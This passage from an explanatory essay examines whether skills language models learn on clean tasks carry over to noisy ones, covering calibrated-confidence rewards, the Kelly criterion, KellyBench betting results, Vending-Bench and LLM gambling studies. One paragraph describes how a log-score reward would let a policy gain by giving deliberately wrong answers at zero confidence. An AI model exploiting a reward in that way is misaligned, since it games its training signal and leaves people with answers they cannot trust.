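Greater general ability doesn't reliably make a model robust to noise. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), the source of Chen's noisy tests, found no strong link between reasoning ability and robustness. In Zhou's tests, a failed call lowered the score of one family's 32-billion-parameter model by 39.6 points and that of its 8-billion-parameter model by 29.6.

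In all these tests of language models, the noise made the task harder but left it solvable. The customer still wanted something definite, and a second call to the right tool still earned a full score. The tests didn't include cases like the phone company's discount, where a policy can do everything right and still lose the customer.

### Answering with a probability

Noisy outcomes call for probabilities, but the usual reward in mathematics, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, doesn't reward a policy for giving them. Suppose a policy assigns one answer a 55% chance of being right and another 45%. Giving the first answer earns 0.55 on average, whether the policy presents it as certain or as a guess. Answering "I don't know" earns 0, so even an answer with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average.

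Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that doubt counts. Their model gives an answer and then a confidence $q$ that the answer is right. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

which is the ordinary reward plus a negative Brier score. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the reward is highest on average when $q=p$, and it then averages $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the policy does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

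The scoring rule matters here in a way that it doesn't in forecasting. With the log score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and an accurate confidence would earn 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The policy would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which would earn 0. A forecasting policy can't do this because it doesn't choose whether the event happens.

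Damani and colleagues trained one version of a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed at least one of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They then tested each version on its own kind of task and on several others.

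| Training | Accuracy, own task | Calibration error, own task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right or wrong only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
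| Mathematics: with Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

For the models trained only on whether their answers were right, accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 1. This means they gave almost every answer near-certain confidence, so their calibration error was nearly equal to the share of answers they got wrong. Their calibration still improved on the tasks they were trained on, because they made fewer mistakes there, but it got worse on other tasks.

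Training with the Brier score improved calibration in every case with little loss of accuracy, but a calibration error of 0.21 or 0.25 on new tasks is still large. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt. Prompting the HotpotQA model trained on whether its answers were right or wrong to analyse its own uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Later studies confirm the overconfidence but disagree about how much fixing it reduces accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, and its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 88% to over 98%. When they added a Brier score, as Damani and colleagues had, calibration improved but accuracy fell noticeably below that of GRPO alone.

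They explain the loss as a conflict between updates that improve accuracy and updates that improve calibration. When a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to be its more confident ones, making right answers more likely also raises its confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. This doesn't contradict Damani's proof, which concerns the policy with the highest possible reward, because the same policy can be best for both goals even if the updates conflict during training.

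Ma and colleagues therefore rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, using each reward to train only that part of the text. Part of the confidence reward compares the stated confidence with the share of correct answers among all attempts at the same question, which is less noisy than the result of a single attempt. Accuracy then matched GRPO's, and calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

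Two more methods seem to avoid the trade-off. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports better calibration than GRPO with equal or higher accuracy on mathematics. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that both accuracy and calibration improved in mathematics and code. The loss of accuracy therefore looks like a flaw in particular training methods, though the winning method's developers ran each of these comparisons.

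A model that is perfectly calibrated on mathematics may still not be a good forecaster. The answer to an equation is already right or wrong, so 70% confidence in it reflects the limits of the model's ability. A 70% chance that a customer stays also reflects things that nobody can know yet. Damani's tests on new tasks all had fixed answers, and the CRISPR models from the forecasting experiments trained directly on uncertain results. These studies therefore don't show whether calibration learned on mathematics carries over to events that depend on luck.

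### A habit that fails when bets repeat

A policy can also act badly even when its estimate of the odds is exactly right. Suppose it starts with $1 and can bet repeatedly on an event with a 60% chance of happening. Each bet either doubles the stake or loses it. The policy chooses the fraction $f$ of its money to stake each time.

Each bet multiplies its average wealth by

$$0.6(1+f)+0.4(1-f)=1+0.2f$$

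which is highest when $f=1$. Staking everything therefore maximises average wealth, however many bets there are. But the policy keeps its money only if it wins every time. After ten bets, the chance of this is 0.6%, and after twenty it is about 1 in 27,000. As with the adviser's bet earlier, a tiny chance of an enormous fortune keeps the average high.

To see what usually happens, it helps to follow the logarithm of wealth, which turns repeated multiplication into addition. Its average growth per bet is

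$$g(f)=0.6\ln(1+f)+0.4\ln(1-f)$$

The growth is greatest where the slope is zero:

$$\frac{0.6}{1+f}=\frac{0.4}{1-f}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad f=0.2$$

At this stake, $g$ is about 0.02, so wealth typically grows by about 2% per bet. The table shows the results of 100 bets at several stakes. Typical wealth is the median, which comes from 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Share of wealth staked | Average wealth after 100 bets | Typical wealth after 100 bets |
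|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.24 | $4.50 |
| 20% | $50.50 | $7.49 |
| 40% | $2,200 | $0.78 |
| 100% | $83 million | $0 |

This way of choosing stakes is the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give the general formula for a bet that pays $r$ times the stake:

$$f^*=\frac{rp-(1-p)}{r}$$

The mathematician Edward Thorp used the Kelly criterion for blackjack in the 1960s, according to *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025).

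Staking everything is sensible for a policy trained only on separate tasks. On a mathematics test, committing fully to the most likely answer earns the highest average reward, and a wrong answer doesn't reduce what the next problem is worth. A policy could also learn to stake everything from short betting games. Over three bets, staking everything gives an average final wealth of $1.73, while staking 20% gives $1.12. Training that rewards average final wealth therefore favours staking everything, but a policy that does so for a hundred bets in a row will almost certainly go broke.

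The reward causes this problem, and changing the reward fixes it. In KellyBench, the reward after round $t$ is $\ln(W_{t+1}/W_t)$, where $W_t$ is the wealth before that round. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth, so the policy with the highest average reward also has the fastest long-run growth. Losing everything earns a reward of minus infinity.

Overconfidence, the usual result of right-or-wrong training, is expensive in this game. Grady and colleagues express growth as

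$$g=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\Vert\,q)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\Vert\,p)$$

where $p^*$ stands for the true probabilities, $q$ for those implied by the odds and $p$ for those the bettor believes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures here how far $q$ or $p$ is from the truth. A bettor gains only by being closer to the truth than the market. In the example, the odds imply 50% and the true chance is 60%. A policy that believes 70% would stake 40% of its money and slowly lose it, although it is right that the bet is a good one.

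For this reason, experienced gamblers often stake less than the formula recommends. If the true chance is only 55%, staking 20% produces no growth, while staking 10% gains about 0.5% per bet. If the chance is 60%, staking 10% still gives three-quarters of the maximum growth rate.

### Markets, simulated businesses and gambling

Grady and colleagues tested whether leading language models could manage such risks. Each model received £220 and bet on matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. It had past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and could write its own prediction programs. After each of the 120 match days, it saw the results and could change its strategy.

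Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and several models lost everything in some runs. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. The rules required at least one bet on every match day, but the bet could be as small as a penny. Betting a penny each match day would have lost at most £1.20, or about 0.5%, and beaten every model's average result.

Even a model that learned well could lose to bookmakers, because the odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3% and came from shortly before kick-off, when they already reflect most public information. The models' failure to protect their money is stronger evidence of poor learning. Grady and colleagues found that the models rarely adapted after losses and made little allowance for errors in their own estimates. They also judged the models' strategies on a 52-point scale, which they developed with advice from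 experts who had worked at betting funds. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 26.5% of the points.

The prompt and the surrounding software could have held the models back. Grady and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 research papers on betting in one test and different agent software in another, but it still lost money on average. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

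Five runs per model are also very few. Someone who makes 120 of the 60% bets at the ideal stake still ends with a loss about 15% of the time. If the chance of winning is 52% and the stake is the ideal 4%, that rises to about 43%. The runs all used the same season, so one surprising result could hurt every run that had bet on the favourite. The test is good evidence that these models mostly lost money, but weak evidence about which model was better.

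Simulated businesses are more complex, which makes failures harder to explain. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a vending machine, orders stock and sets prices. Some runs went very well, but even the best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had runs that failed completely. Typically, the model misunderstood its situation, for example by believing an order had already arrived, and then drifted into irrelevant activity or gave up. A model with this problem would fail even if customers were perfectly predictable.

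Later simulations differ in how much chance they include. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), *Vending-Bench* varies from run to run because a language model writes the suppliers' replies, while YC-Bench simulates a deterministic year at a start-up. Comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of noise, because the businesses differ in many other ways. *AutoVend* (2026) says that final profits alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so researchers have begun to trace gains and losses to individual actions.

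Games of chance are simpler. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes an experiment in which six models gambled with either a fixed bet of $10 or a bet they chose between $5 and $100. All six went bankrupt more often when they could choose the amount, perhaps partly because bigger bets can empty an account faster.

The models overreacted to single results when they could choose their bets. With the fixed bet, the share of the balance at stake rose by 10% after a loss because the balance was smaller. When the models could choose, it rose by 58%, so they were raising their bets after losing. It also rose by 28% after a win. Neither reaction was justified, because in a game with fixed odds a single result is almost no help in predicting the next one. In the tool-choice experiment with written lessons, models overreacted similarly to one unlucky failure, though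 some avoided this completely.

These tests don't show that clean training caused the mistakes, because they used finished models that differ in size, training text and much else. People also raise their bets after losing, and the models may have picked up the habit from text. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training on mathematics or code, with the same prompt and many runs of each.

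The tests also measure only how a model adapts within one long run, while its parameters stay fixed. Evidence about further training on noisy results is indirect. Mantic's forecasting model started as a reasoning model that OpenAI had already trained with reinforcement learning, and it improved when it trained on real questions. The earlier training on clean tasks evidently didn't prevent this, but finding out whether it helped would require a comparison with a version of the model that skipped it.

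### When transfer succeeded and when it failed

Skill from clean environments carried over when noise changed how often an action worked but not which action was best, and when training had already covered most of the situations that noise produces. In Pac-Man, that coverage meant the agents had explored nearly the same combinations of situation and action. For Chen's models, it meant long conversations in which they could recover from their own mistakes. Some noise in training then helped further, as long as the models also had clean attempts to learn from.

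Transfer failed when the noisy task needed something the clean task never rewarded. Training gives a model no incentive to persist if it never has to call a tool twice, and no incentive to express doubt if a guess gets the same reward as a certain answer. A policy that starts each problem afresh never learns to keep money in reserve.

Developers can supply much of this without real-world results, by adding faulty tools, a Brier score or a reward based on the logarithm of wealth. The phone company could train its policy on all three in a simulator before using it with customers. But the simulator can't show how many at-risk customers a discount will keep. In the earlier example, measuring that would still take about 1,370 customers in each group.
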